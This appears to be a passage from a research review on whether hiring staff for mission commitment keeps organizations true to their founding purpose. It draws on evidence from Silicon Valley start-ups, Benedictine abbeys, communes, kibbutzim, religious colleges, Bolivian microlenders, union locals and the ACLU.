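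The 2006 paper does not show that firms hiring for cultural fit "grow at the slowest rates" after they go public, a claim Grant's talk popularized. The paper covers 42 firms that went public after the researchers first visited them. Market value grew slowest at firms founded as autocracies, by about 5% a month less than at engineering firms. It grew fastest at star firms, by about 6% a month more than at engineering firms. At commitment firms it grew by about 2% a month less than at engineering firms, a difference that chance could easily produce.

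The firms that hired for cultural fit did trail the star firms by more than chance would readily explain, but the difference disappeared when the researchers classified firms by the current chief executive's model instead of the founder's. A sample of 42 firms is too small to settle whether the gap is real. If it is, falling behind by 2% a month would leave a company worth about half as much as its rival after three years. Grant attributed the gap to groupthink caused by hiring for fit, but the researchers measured market value, not how anyone made decisions.

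If the commitment firms really were less likely to fail, it was probably for the reason Grant gave, that their staff were "willing to do whatever it takes to save the company." That willingness is valuable in most businesses, but it could undermine the mission of a safety-focused organization if leaders say survival requires weakening a safety rule.

### When leaders changed the model

Four of the 11 commitment firms had left the model by the time the researchers interviewed their chief executives. (The 2001 paper, which seems to classify one firm differently, reports five.) All four had moved to mixtures that matched none of the five models. The other seven (64%) had kept the model, compared with 52% of the firms founded on the other four models, but with so few firms that difference means little. Bureaucracies kept their model about as often (five of eight), so there is no sign that a culture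 of belonging protected a founder's design better than written procedures did.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how many of the 156 firms changed. A table comparing founders with chief executives implies 40%, the text gives 49%, and the figures used in the main analysis add up to 48%. The table's figure is probably lower because many founders described a mixture outside the five models, and a firm that moved from one such mixture to another would look unchanged in the table.

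The estimated hazard, the rate at which firms still operating fail, was about three times as high in firms that had changed their model as in firms that had not. For example, if 0.2% of unchanged firms and 0.6% of changed firms failed each month, 11% of the unchanged firms and 30% of the changed ones would be gone after five years. Hiring an outsider as chief executive without changing the model did not raise the hazard appreciably.

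Some of that gap probably reflects problems the firms had before the change. Hannan told Rigoglioso (2007), who summarized the research for Stanford's business school, that firms often changed how they managed people to cut costs, sometimes under pressure from investors when money was short. Firms in that position were already more likely to fail. The researchers established that the changes came before the failures, and they controlled for revenue, industry and venture-capital funding, but they could not see everything an investor could, such as how many months of cash a firm had left.

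Besley and Ghatak's model implies that leaders will hesitate to change course if disappointed staff would make the change damaging. The change appears to have been very damaging for these start-ups, yet between 40% and half of them made it. Some leaders may not have known how damaging it would be, and others may have thought they had no choice. Hannan thought that formal controls work better as a company grows, but that a firm built on belonging or on star employees takes a serious risk by adopting them. Growth is therefore likely to put the most strain on the companies whose staff have the most reason to object.

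Changing the model seems to have done more damage when familiar leaders did it. Among the firms that went public, those that had changed their model without bringing in an outside chief executive grew in value by about 5% a month less than unchanged firms. Where an outsider had also taken over, the gap was 3% a month. Hannan and colleagues suggest that employees feel more betrayed when the people who made the original promises break them. Over three years, a gap of 5% a month would make the unchanged company worth almost six times as much. This figure has been widely repeated, but it comes from 42 firms and is better evidence that the change did damage than of how much.

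### Who left

The 2001 paper studied employee turnover, using annual figures from 101 of the firms for 1991 to 1995. The average firm lost about 13% of its staff each year. Firms that had departed further from their founders' ideas about attachment, selection and control had higher turnover.

The researchers analyzed the square root of turnover, to stop a few extreme firms from dominating the result, and this seems to have led them to understate it. Their simplest equation is

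√turnover = 2.594 + 0.660 × (number of dimensions changed).

A firm that changed nothing has a predicted turnover of 2.594², or about 7%, and a firm that changed all three dimensions has (2.594 + 1.98)², or about 21%. The difference is 14 percentage points. The paper gives 3.9 points, which is the square of 1.98 alone.

Changes in the model often came with new leaders. Among firms still run by a founder, 57% had kept the original model on all three dimensions, compared with 23% of firms run by someone else. Turnover was also higher under new chief executives, but most of that effect disappeared after controlling for changes in the model, so employees were apparently reacting more to the new terms than to the new boss. This matters for founders who rely on belonging, because the project had found that commitment and star firms were more likely than others to replace their founder with an outside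 chief executive, and did so sooner.

Baron and colleagues concluded that the departures had come disproportionately from the longest-serving staff, who may have become disenchanted, rather than from new recruits who had expected the old culture. The firms had not reported who left, so the researchers inferred this from how long current employees had been there. For each dimension that had changed, the share of staff who had arrived in the last six months was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share who had been there five years or more was about 5 points lower, after allowing for overall turnover.

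The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it has two weaknesses. Rapid hiring also raises the share of newcomers and lowers the share of veterans, and they controlled for a firm's size but not directly for how fast it was hiring that year. Their turnover figures also don't separate people who quit from people who were pushed out, and a chief executive who wants to change the company may push some people out.

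Even so, the result fits Hirschman's worry about exit better than anything in the federal records, where elections had little effect on departures among lower-ranking staff. The people who left the start-ups seem to have been those who had joined on the founder's terms. If a change of purpose has the same effect, the staff will increasingly be people who have known only the new purpose.

But a veteran's departure doesn't prove conviction. Experienced engineers in the Valley could find another job without moving, and many had stock options they could eventually cash in. Someone who had stayed mostly for the options might leave at the same time as someone who was disillusioned.

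Among the 54 firms with complete figures, revenue grew more slowly where turnover was higher, but this cost evidently did not stop these leaders.

### Fit on arrival and fit acquired later

The Stanford project compared companies, so it cannot show whether the employees who fitted best when hired were the ones who stayed. In *Enculturation Trajectories* (2018), Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues studied this at one mid-sized American technology company whose personnel chief said it put great weight on hiring for cultural fit. They analyzed 10.24 million internal emails that 601 employees exchanged between 2009 and 2014.

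They measured fit by comparing how an employee wrote with how the employee's correspondents wrote. A program sorted the words in each email into 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swearing. The categories capture style more than subject, so two engineers discussing the same fault would not score as similar just for using the same technical terms. For each month, let *O* be the share of each category in the emails an employee sent, *I* the share in those the employee received, and *M* the average of the two. The distance between them is

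JS = ½ Σ *O* log₂(*O*/*M*) + ½ Σ *I* log₂(*I*/*M*),

where Σ means adding up over all the categories. The distance is 0 if the two sets of emails have identical proportions and 1 if they have no category in common. Fit is the negative logarithm of this distance, so it rises as the distance shrinks.

Despite the company's screening, newcomers varied greatly in how well they fitted. On average they started well below the company norm and reached it by the end of their first year. An employee near the bottom of the range of fit had a 46% chance of being asked to leave within three years, four times the chance of an employee in the middle.

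Good fit on arrival and fast adaptation in the first six months both lowered the risk of being asked to leave. Newcomers who started with poor fit and adapted fast did better than those who started with good fit and adapted slowly. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the capacity to adapt matters at least as much as fit on arrival. Their comparison somewhat favors adaptation, because it uses the 25th and 75th percentiles for fit on arrival but the 5th and 95th for speed of adaptation. The result is still a reason for founders to put effort into helping new hires adapt as well as into interviews.

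Neither measure clearly predicted who would quit. Until about halfway through their time at the company, the 56 people who left by choice fitted in, on average, as well as those who stayed. Then their writing began to diverge from their colleagues'. The researchers interpret this as weakening attachment, though some may already have decided to leave. Interviews for cultural fit therefore seem to give founders some idea of whom they will want to keep, but little idea of who will quit.

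The same process could remove dissenters. If a company's culture shifts, an employee who still behaves as everyone did at the start no longer fits in. The email measure cannot show how often this happens, because it covers writing style, not opinions about the company's purpose.

*Two-Sided Cultural Fit*, a newer paper, distinguishes more carefully than earlier work between sharing an organization's prevailing values and reading its cultural code correctly. It links shared values to people's attachment to the group. An applicant can learn the code from a company's website and a few conversations with its staff, so asking how a candidate would behave at the company may test only whether they have learned the code.

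## Religious orders and communes: centuries of strict selection

Start-ups rarely last long enough to show whether choosing people by their values preserves an organization's purpose through many changes of leader. Monasteries do last that long, and few organizations ask more of people who want to join. If Zald and Ash were right that strict entry requirements make an organization less open to pressure to change its goals, monasteries are a good place to look for the effect.

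### What became of 133 abbeys

Benedictine monks live by a rule that Benedict of Nursia wrote in the sixth century, and each abbey governs itself. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) covers all 133 abbeys of Benedictine monks that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. The study includes abbeys that failed, so its figures largely avoid survivorship bias.

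By 2008 these abbeys had an average life of 604 years. The researchers then ignored the years before 1000, when a distinct Benedictine way of life had not yet formed, and left out temporary closures. They also counted an abbey as two foundations if it closed completely and later reopened. That gave 150 foundations with an average life of 463 years.

| How the abbey ended | Number | Share | Average life (years) |
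|---|---|---|---|
| Still open | 25 | 17% | 287 |
| Closed by outside forces | 79 | 53% | 568 |
| Closed voluntarily | 6 | 4% | 540 |
| Mismanagement | 20 | 13% | 387 |
| Became a collegiate church | 11 | 7% | 313 |
| Control failure, including hostile takeover | 9 | 6% | 325 |

Most of the closures with outside causes came during the Reformation in the sixteenth century or the secularization of the early nineteenth, when governments dissolved monasteries. Rost and colleagues attribute the closures in the last three rows, just over a quarter of the total, to internal failures.

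The 11 abbeys that became collegiate churches are the closest thing in these data to mission drift. A collegiate church was a community of clergy who could own private property and had other freedoms that monks lacked. Rost and colleagues think most of these changes reflected the leaders' desire for wealth. (They give the share as 6%, but 11 of 150 is 7%.) The abbey at Ellwangen became a collegiate church in 1460 and lasted until 1802, so anyone who measured only survival would count it as a success.

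The 7% figure understates the risk, because an abbey that a government closed in 1803 had no further chance to drift. Multiplying the number of foundations in each row by their average life gives a total of about 69,000 years, or one change per 6,300 years of abbey life. Each abbey therefore had about a 1.6% chance of changing per century. But the risk was very uneven. Six abbeys on the researchers' list became collegiate churches or similar chapters of knights between 1460 and 1523. Rost and colleagues say such changes were most common when abbeys were short of money and discipline had failed.

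Becoming a collegiate church is also an extreme form of drift, so an abbey whose monks lived in luxury for fifty years and then reformed would count as never having drifted. Rost and colleagues note that individual monks sometimes owned a great deal, although the order always came back to Benedict's rule. It is also not always clear whether an abbey failed because of internal problems or outside pressure. Biburg, for instance, closed in 1554 during the Reformation, but by then it had run out of monks and had disciplinary and economic problems.

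### Four stages of entry

A man who wants to become a Benedictine, whatever his credentials, first lives in the abbey for a few months while he considers whether to stay. He then spends a year as a novice, studying the rule, scripture and church law while the monks judge whether he is suitable. If they accept him, he takes temporary vows for three years and begins an apprenticeship or further study. He can take final vows only after those three years, and only if the existing members approve him. The final vows bind him and the abbey to each other for life and allow him to vote with the other members.

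The process takes more than four years, compared with nine to twelve months for the Peace Corps. It combines self-selection with screening, because the candidate can change his mind at any point before the final vows. It also gives the monks much better information than an interview would. A coached applicant can give the right answers for an hour, but would find it much harder to keep pretending for four years in front of people he eats and prays with every day.

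Rost and colleagues suggest that companies could copy this by judging candidates during a trial period instead of relying on grades and references. That seems sensible, but a company competing for scarce engineers could hardly ask them to wait four years for a permanent job. It would also have to decide who makes the final choice. The members of an abbey choose who joins, so a new abbot cannot simply fill it with people who share his aims.

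This account of entry comes from the order's modern constitutions. Rost and colleagues list selection among the practices Benedictines argued about and changed over the centuries, so an abbey in 1300 may have chosen its monks quite differently.

### Elections and inspections

Benedictines continue their training after they join, and Rost and colleagues describe this socialization as lasting a lifetime. Monks pray together several times a day and listen to dinner readings on subjects ranging from the Bible to politics and their abbey's history. They elect their abbot, traditionally for life, though some abbeys now limit the term to 12 years. They also vote on admitting new members and on major business decisions.

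In *Back to the Future*, Inauen, Rost and colleagues (2010) studied how well this worked at the Swiss abbey of Engelberg from 1120 to 2009, using biographies in historical chronicles to classify its abbots as good or bad. One of the bad abbots, Johann Strin, took over in 1442, wasted the abbey's fortune and spent more time with women in Lucerne than in the monastery. Under Ulrich Stalder, described in the chronicles as lazy and careless, the people of the valley revolted against the abbey in 1488.

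Good abbots served for 19.4 years on average and bad ones for 7.5. Monks in principle chose their abbots for life, but they had apparently found ways to remove bad ones. Some of the gap may exist because chroniclers had more reason to criticize an abbot who was forced out.

The way an abbot came to power mattered more. Inauen and colleagues' percentages imply that outsiders interfered in the election of 10 of the 39 abbots for whom this is known, and that seven of those 10 turned out badly, compared with four of the 29 whom the monks chose freely. Interference probably came at bad times, when any abbot would have struggled, so the difference may overstate the benefit of a free vote.

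Strict entry did not keep bad leaders out. Of the 10 bad abbots whose origins are known, eight were already Benedictines, from Engelberg or another abbey, so most had presumably gone through some version of the usual training. When abbots failed, the monks put pressure on them and relied on outside inspectors.

In these inspections, called visitations, monks from other abbeys in the same regional association spend several days at an abbey every four to five years. They check its accounts and interview every member about discipline, relations between the monks and their superiors, and abuse of authority. The visitors discuss their findings with the abbot and then present them to the whole community. Because they are Benedictines, they know what an abbey is supposed to be, but they don't depend on the abbot they are judging.

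### Can selection take the credit?

The Benedictine data can't show how much of this stability came from selection, because every abbey in the sample belonged to the same order and had broadly similar rules for entry, elections and inspections. To isolate the effect of selection, researchers would need to compare them with abbeys that admitted almost anyone but were otherwise the same.

A later study, *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures* (Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues, 2014), had more variation. It surveyed Catholic religious communities of men in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and analyzed 96 of them. The survey asked leaders whether visitations concentrated on money or on rules and spiritual life. It ended in April 2010, just as reports of sexual abuse in Catholic institutions were causing a national scandal in Germany, so the researchers could compare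 the leaders' answers with what was reported about each community.

Fourteen of the communities that had answered the survey were severely affected by the scandal. Leaders had also reported other serious violations, such as broken vows and wasted assets. About a quarter of the 96 communities had one kind of trouble or the other, and it was much less common where visitors concentrated on rules and spiritual life. The estimated odds ratio was 0.12, where the odds are the chance of trouble divided by the chance of no trouble. For example, if a community whose visitors concentrated on money had a 33% chance of trouble, one whose visitors concentrated on rules and spiritual life would have about a 5% chance.

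That effect is too large to take literally, because the researchers estimated it from about 24 troubled communities while controlling for 11 other factors. They also warn that people abused in a close-knit order may feel too obligated to the order to report it. If so, some of the communities that looked healthy had abuse that went unreported.

The researchers did not measure how strictly each community selected its members. They call selection central to monastic governance but say it plays "a minor part" in visitations. The study therefore suggests that, among communities that all select carefully, the kind of inspection matters, but it can't show what careful selection contributes.

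It does show that careful selection is not enough. Inauen and colleagues left out cases with a lone offender and assumed that in the others many members had known about the abuse and concealed it. They partly blame groupthink, a close group's tendency to suppress doubts, and a Catholic habit of protecting the church's reputation at all costs. These men had devoted their lives to a religious purpose, but many seem to have protected the institution when its interests conflicted with that purpose. The visitors could have exposed the abuse, but a community knows in advance when they are coming and has time to hide problems.

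Rost and colleagues name groupthink as a weakness of the monastic model too. They add that close groups can depend too much on a few respected people, who may then abuse their power. Their third concern is lifelong commitment. Monks get a strong voice partly because they can't easily leave, but very high barriers to leaving can also make people give up. The researchers advise companies to encourage commitment without making it hard to leave, and to hire people from varied backgrounds. A founder who follows that advice loses some of what may have kept the abbeys stable.

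### Communes that asked a lot of their members

Communes varied more than abbeys in what they demanded of members. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected records of the rules and rituals that 83 American communes imposed in the nineteenth century. They were testing costly signaling theory, which holds that demanding rituals and taboos help a group cooperate. Such demands may help partly by putting off free riders, who want to live off other people's work, much as modest pay puts off applicants who want only money.

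The results supported only parts of the theory. According to an *Economist* report quoted by the blog Overcoming Bias, secular communes were up to four times as likely as religious ones to break up in any given year. Religious communes lasted longer if they imposed more constraints, but secular ones did not. The report's explanation was that constraints sustain cooperation only when members consider them sacred.

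If 2% of religious communes and 8% of secular ones dissolved each year, a fourfold difference, 60% of the religious ones would still exist after 25 years, but only 12% of the secular ones.

This is discouraging for a secular organization that hopes to secure commitment by asking for sacrifices. Some secular causes may inspire belief as strong as a religion's, and staff may accept a burden more readily if they can see it prevents harm. That is a guess, because the communes were not trying to prevent harm to outsiders.

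Evidence from modern communes is weaker still. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) followed 454 groups listed in a 1995 directory to see which were still active in 2000. Of those with a religious path, 86% had survived, compared with 78% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant once the study controlled for other factors. Large communes, old communes and those that owned their land lasted longer. Earlier researchers, including Rosabeth Kanter and Benjamin Zablocki, had found that communes with stricter admission failed less often.

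Bader and colleagues tested demanding entry by checking whether a commune charged a fee to join. Communes that did had about twice the odds of surviving, after adjusting for other factors, but only 233 communes had complete data, so a difference that large could easily be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't rule out an effect. A fee is also a poor test of commitment, because it measures what people can pay as much as what they believe. The directory also left out traditional monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a Christian group that shares its property, so the sample lacked some of the most demanding communities.

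Both studies measured survival, which Bader and colleagues distinguish from success, and neither shows whether a community kept its ideals under pressure.

### Which kibbutzim kept equal sharing

The Israeli kibbutzim provide better evidence on that question because outsiders can check whether they kept their founding principle. For decades, members shared their income equally, whatever work they did. Abramitzky explains in *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality–Incentives Trade-off* that an economist would expect this to fail, partly because the most able members can earn more by leaving.

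In the late 1980s, a financial crisis hit some kibbutzim much harder than others. Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, used this difference to study what kept people sharing. Members with the highest earning potential were the most likely to leave. Members could enjoy their kibbutz's wealth only by staying, so wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer people and stayed more equal. Ideology also helped preserve equality. According to Ben-Porath and Palgi, kibbutzim began replacing equal sharing with market-based wages in the late 1990s.

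Shared belief therefore seems to have protected the founding principle, but wealth also protected it. When a kibbutz lost its wealth in the crisis, its most productive members had a stronger reason to leave, and equality depended on their staying. This fits Hirschman's point that the people with the best alternatives leave first, although these members left because they could earn more elsewhere, not necessarily because the kibbutz had disappointed them.

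The study doesn't show whether the more ideological kibbutzim had chosen their members more carefully, trained them better or attracted people who believed more strongly. It also concerns a principle that cost the most able members money every month. A safety-focused organization may ask its members for a sacrifice only occasionally, when it has to delay a product or turn down a contract, and members who have never made one may not know how they would respond.

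### Colleges that stopped hiring for faith

American churches founded hundreds of colleges, and most of the early ones now have little connection with their founding church. *The Decline and Fall of the Christian College*, a 1991 First Things essay by the Catholic theologian James Burtchaell, explains how this happened at Vanderbilt University. Southern Methodists planned the university, but Cornelius Vanderbilt, a shipping and railroad magnate, provided most of the money.

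Its president chose the early faculty himself and never restricted jobs to Methodists, although by the 1880s he was hiring Methodists to replace the Episcopalians and Presbyterians who left. James Kirkland became chancellor in 1893. He was a practicing Methodist who taught Sunday school, but he thought the university should be broadly Christian rather than Methodist, and he wanted the best scholars he could get.

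In 1901 Bishop Warren Candler proposed that the university prefer Methodists when candidates were otherwise equal, and the trustees agreed unanimously. Three years later Kirkland nominated a Baptist as dean. Candler pointed out that 11 of the 19 teachers in that department were not Methodists and that only one of the university's deans was. A motion to delay the appointment failed by one vote. When Kirkland told the trustees that he intended to resign, the kind of tactic Michels described, they gave him a vote of confidence and promised only to seek the best scholars "of unquestioned loyalty to Christ."

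The trustees' rule had not changed whom the university hired, because it left the hiring to Chancellor Kirkland, who disagreed with it. Money also helped him. He told the trustees that he had never met a donor who opposed his broad policy, and the church had paid less than a tenth of the $300,000 it had promised Vanderbilt from a fund drive.

It is debatable whether this was drift. Some founders had wanted a seminary under the bishops and others a modern university without religious tests, so Kirkland could claim to be faithful to one of the original purposes. The university also became a much better place for scholarship. But Burtchaell argues that the people who loosened the ties between colleges and churches were mostly sincere believers who expected the faith to continue without those ties. If he is right, a founder can't rely on committed leaders to see which rules the organization's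 purpose depends on.

In *The Decline and Fall of the Christian College (II)*, Burtchaell described Catholic colleges repeating the process between about 1950 and 1990. They wanted better scholars and more independence from the bishops, and several removed the clergy's majority on their boards. When New York State offered grants in the late 1960s that religious institutions could not receive, 90% of the state's Catholic colleges promptly declared themselves nonsectarian, and one took the crucifixes down from its classroom walls.

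The colleges also recruited non-Catholic teachers without telling them frankly what the religious commitment required. Burtchaell thought that a college would soon lose any quality it consistently ranked below others in hiring. He called his evidence about Catholic colleges only suggestive, since much of it consists of anecdotes from unnamed campuses. *The Struggle for Soul in Christian Higher Education*, in Christian Scholar's Review, recounts how a scholar of Lutheran colleges who had disagreed with Burtchaell concluded years later that Burtchaell had been right. The scholar had been shocked by how little of the Lutheran identity remained at Roanoke College when he went to teach there.

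Colleges have found it hard to start hiring for faith again. In 1990 the Vatican required Catholic universities to keep a majority of Catholics on their faculties, but several American university presidents replied that the rule would have to be adapted to American practice. According to a later CBS News opinion piece, some faculty at Boston College, a Catholic university, were "resistant" to hiring people committed to its religious mission. At Baylor, a Baptist university, the provost promised that the new president would not be allowed to interview faculty candidates.

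Schneider's cycle would predict this resistance once teachers hired without regard to faith help choose their successors. Christianity Today describes a political scientist who joined Rhodes College, a Tennessee college founded by Presbyterians, in about 1991. He told his new colleagues how happy he was to be at a Christian college, but by then hardly anyone there thought of it as one.

Hiring for faith may not be enough if leaders don't share it. The sociologist Christian Smith decided to leave Notre Dame, a Catholic university, after 20 years on its faculty. According to Patheos' *The Tempations of a Christian University*, he complained that its leaders were no longer committed to the Catholic mission and sometimes undermined it.

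Wheaton College in Illinois never gave up its religious test. Notre Dame News' *The Opening of the Evangelical Mind* reported that the college required every teacher to accept its evangelical statement of faith and treated their signature on each year's salary letter as a renewal. To get tenure, teachers also needed the college to approve a 30-to-50-page paper showing how they approached their subject as Christians. No one could meet that requirement with a rehearsed answer, but the statement of faith excluded Jews and most Catholics, however good their scholarship.

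## Nonprofits and social enterprises: case comparisons

Wheaton College can test its teachers' faith because it has written down what they must believe. Few charities or social enterprises can define commitment so exactly. Many pursue two goals at once, and people who share a goal can still disagree about what it requires. An organization may therefore hire people who are sincerely committed to its mission but understand it differently.

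### Social workers and bankers

BancoSol, a Bolivian microlender, grew out of PRODEM, a nonprofit that lent to groups of three to six people who were liable for one another's debts. PRODEM could not keep up with demand as a nonprofit, so in 1992 it moved its lending into BancoSol, the first commercial bank in Latin America to serve only small businesses. A second lender, Los Andes, opened three years later and also took over a nonprofit's loans. *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compares the two to study how an organization can keep both a social and a commercial purpose.

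Both lenders needed loan officers who could judge whether a market trader would repay and cared whether the loan did any good. Hardly anyone in Bolivia had done the job before. BancoSol hired some people from social work and others from banking, and planned to train them to work together. Its first chief executive, Francisco Otero, spoke of "converting social workers into bankers and bankers into social workers."

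The training did not work. *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that the social workers were politically radical and had not expected to work in a bank, while the bankers had not expected to hold meetings in a crowded public market. The former social workers cared most about getting loans to poor entrepreneurs, and the former bankers stressed repayment and interest. *In Search of the Hybrid Ideal* (Battilana, Lee and colleagues, 2012) reports that the two groups resented each other and fought so constantly that the bank could hardly operate.

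Goodwill could not settle these fights. Suppose a trader falls ill and misses two payments. The social worker wants to give her more time because the bank exists to help people like her. The banker wants to collect because a lender that forgives debts soon has nothing left to lend. Both can say they are serving the mission, and neither is obviously wrong.

Los Andes had watched this happen and hired differently. It recruited college graduates with almost no work experience and trained them as microfinance loan officers. Its managers reasoned that people who had never worked in a charity or a bank would more easily accept the purposes of both. Los Andes also tied loan officers' pay to the quality of their loans as well as the number, to keep them from chasing volume at clients' expense. This approach slowed the lender's early growth but proved more sustainable, and BancoSol later adopted a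 similar one.

Battilana and Dorado concluded that an organization with two purposes needs a common identity, and that hiring and socialization are the crucial early means of building one. Their findings only partly support hiring for mission commitment. Los Andes looked for people with no settled loyalty to either purpose, rather than people already committed to the mission, and taught them its purpose after they arrived. Recruits' existing beliefs also mattered at BancoSol, where they set recruits against one another.

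Los Andes's method could plausibly prevent the slow drift that comes from quarrelling or careless staff, but it offers little protection against a change that future leaders want. Graduates who learn the purpose from their employer have nothing else to compare it with, so they have less reason than a former social worker to notice if new managers begin to teach a different one.

### How much of the difference came from hiring?

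Battilana and Dorado caution that hiring and socialization can reduce the tension between two purposes only so far. Events in Bolivia also make the comparison harder to interpret. Between 1996 and 1998, consumer lenders began offering small traders much larger loans than they were used to, according to Caballero, Melgarejo and Ogliastri's *Banco Solidario S.A.* (2016). These lenders paid their agents a commission for increasing the amount lent, and the agents paid little attention to whether borrowers could repay. After the economy slowed, debtors formed associations and demanded full cancellation of their debts. They protested mainly at the consumer lenders' offices, but also at those of BancoSol and Los Andes, according to *Crisis in Bolivian Microfinance* (2001).

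The table gives the share of loans in arrears for all private financial funds, the legal category of specialized lenders that included Los Andes.

| Year | BancoSol | Private financial funds | Other banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 7.0% | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| 2000 | 12.3% | 9.1% | 11.6% |
| 2001 | 14.7% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| 2002 | 9.5% | 7.2% | 17.9% |
| 2004 | 4.2% | 3.1% | 14.5% |

BancoSol did worse than the funds every year, as expected if its staff troubles had hurt its lending. But arrears roughly doubled in both groups between 1999 and 2001, and even BancoSol recovered far better than the ordinary banks. *Commercialization and Mission Drift* (2001), published by CGAP, a research group that promotes financial services for the poor, found that indebted clients had damaged the loan books of every lender in the market. The crisis evidently mattered more than any lender's hiring policy. Arrears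 also measure financial health rather than commitment to the mission, since a lender can have very few bad loans because it has stopped lending to the poor.

On that question, neither bank clearly drifted. BancoSol's average loan rose after it became a bank, but it kept lending mainly to very small businesses. By mid-2005 Los Andes was lending up to $750,000 to small and medium-sized firms, but it still made loans of $50, and its stated purpose had always included medium-sized firms.

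Comparing two cases let Battilana and Dorado trace particular fights to recruits' backgrounds, a link that a survey of 500 lenders would probably miss. But two cases cannot show how often this happens or how much each cause contributed. Los Andes differed from BancoSol in its recruits, training and early growth, and it could learn from BancoSol's mistakes. Any of these could explain why it had less conflict. BancoSol's later change of approach is slightly better evidence because one bank tried both methods, though the bank and the country were also changing for other reasons.

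Evidence from France suggests that people with different convictions can work together well. *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals* (Battilana, 2018) describes French enterprises that hire the long-term unemployed, train them and sell what they make. Social workers want the trainees in counseling and getting help with housing, while production supervisors want them on the line. In some of these firms the two groups blocked each other. The firms that kept doing well both socially and financially held regular meetings where the two groups argued about such trade-offs until they agreed. BancoSol may therefore have lacked a way to settle disputes as much as it lacked the right recruits.

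Battilana also describes a study of an American natural-foods chain that solved the problem differently. The chain employed both idealists and people who mainly wanted it to make money. Managers who already believed in both aims calmed disputes between the two groups and helped each accept the other's values, and the chain favored such managers for promotion. An organization that cannot find enough people committed to its whole mission might do best to put the ones it has in charge.

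Most of these case studies have survivorship bias. Pinz, Englert and Helmig (2024), in *Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations*, studied 14 nonprofit lenders in Peru and Bolivia and concluded that a shared culture with clearly ranked goals kept them stable. They chose only successful lenders because data on failed ones were hard to get, so they could not check whether the failed lenders had a shared culture too. *The Failure of Hybrid Organizations* (2021), a rare study of a struggling microlender, examines a case in Zambia and argues that success stories dominate the field.

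### Activists who changed their unions

Some American unions were trying to recover a purpose they had lost, unlike the Bolivian lenders, who were trying to keep theirs. By the 1990s most union locals (local branches) spent their time negotiating contracts and handling grievances for existing members and did little to recruit other workers, as Michels's account of party leaders would predict. In *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, Voss and Sherman (2000) try to explain why some locals had nonetheless become more radical.

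The study covered 14 locals in northern California that belonged to three national unions, representing service workers, hotel and restaurant staff, and food and retail workers. It drew on interviews with 29 organizers and officials. It assessed whether a local had changed by looking at how many staff recruited new workers rather than serving existing members, what training the local offered, and whether the local used tactics such as community alliances and public campaigns against companies.

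About a third of the locals had fully changed. According to Voss's summary, *What it Takes for Unions to Enlarge Their Mission*, each of these had hired at least half its staff from outside the membership, and almost all of those hires had worked in other social movements. The recruits brought tactics and a broader idea of what a union was for. In the other locals, members often wanted the services they were used to, and many staff feared losing power or even their jobs.

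This is the clearest evidence in these cases that hiring people for their convictions can reverse a conservative turn. But each changed local had also been through a crisis that brought in new leaders, and each had money and trained organizers from its national union. In some cases the national union had taken control of the local and installed leaders who wanted to recruit more workers. Those leaders made the decisions, and the activists they hired carried them out. With about five successes, all of which had the activists, the crisis and the national union's support, nobody can say whether one or two of these would have been enough.

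*Democracy, Militancy, and Union Revitalization, The DeMReV Model of Union Renewal* (2018) extends Voss and Sherman's account and argues that members need democratic power to overcome entrenched leaders, who tend to oppose reform. If members can force reform, a founder has reason to protect their votes, whereas reform that depends on the national union requires the right people at the top.

New recruits also have to stay. *Why Lead Labor?*, by Ganz, Voss and Strauss, followed rising leaders in California unions from 1984 to 2001. It found that age, sex and similar traits could not explain their careers, but their accounts of what they wanted to achieve, and how those aims changed, helped explain why some stayed and others left.

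The locals that changed resumed organizing, but the labor movement as a whole kept shrinking. The Nation's *Can't Workers of the World Unite?* reported that unions in the main American federation claimed to recruit about half a million members a year, while the share of workers in unions kept falling, even in most of the industries where they had organized best.

Whether all of this was a recovery is also debatable. Voss calls it enlarging the mission, but a member who joined for help with grievances and now hears about civil disobedience could reasonably call it drift. The activists were committed to the interests of all workers, while many members were committed to a union that looked after its own members. Both purposes have a long history in American labor, and hiring the activists helped settle which one the local would pursue.

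### Free speech at the American Civil Liberties Union

Critics of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) say that committed recruits have pulled it away from its purpose. The ACLU has defended constitutional rights in court since 1920, and it became famous for defending people its own members despised. In 1977 it defended a neo-Nazi group's right to march in Skokie, Illinois, where many Holocaust survivors lived, and thousands of members resigned.

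In August 2017 the ACLU's Virginia branch helped the organizer of a white-nationalist rally keep his permit for a park in Charlottesville. One of the marchers drove his car into a crowd and killed Heather Heyer. About 200 ACLU employees then signed a letter arguing that a rigid position on free speech was undermining the organization's work for racial justice. The ACLU's director, Anthony Romero, soon said it would not represent groups that wanted to march with guns.

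The following year Wendy Kaminer, a former board member, published an article in the *Wall Street Journal* about the ACLU's internal guidelines for choosing cases. The guidelines included possible harm to marginalized groups among the factors for lawyers to consider when deciding whether to defend a speaker. Kaminer saw this as a retreat from free expression. David Cole, the legal director, replied that the guidelines reaffirmed the ACLU's commitment to defend speech it hates and only spelled out the drawbacks that an organization with several goals has to weigh.

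The critics' best figures come from Michael Powell's 2021 article in the *New York Times*. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, the ACLU's budget nearly tripled to more than $300 million and its number of lawyers doubled, but only four of them specialized in free speech, the same number as a decade earlier. Powell described older lawyers who thought free speech had to come first and younger colleagues who did not. Ira Glasser, who ran the ACLU until 2001, worried that it was becoming one more progressive group and that nobody else would do its old job.

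The ACLU's conduct partly supports the critics. The specialists' share of the legal staff had halved, but their number had not fallen, and other ACLU lawyers also take speech cases. The ACLU has also continued to defend its opponents. In 2023 it argued in court that a judge's gag order on Trump was too broad. In 2024 it represented the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group it often disagrees with, before the Supreme Court and won unanimously. The ACLU's leaders still chose its cases, though the 200 signatories could press their view.

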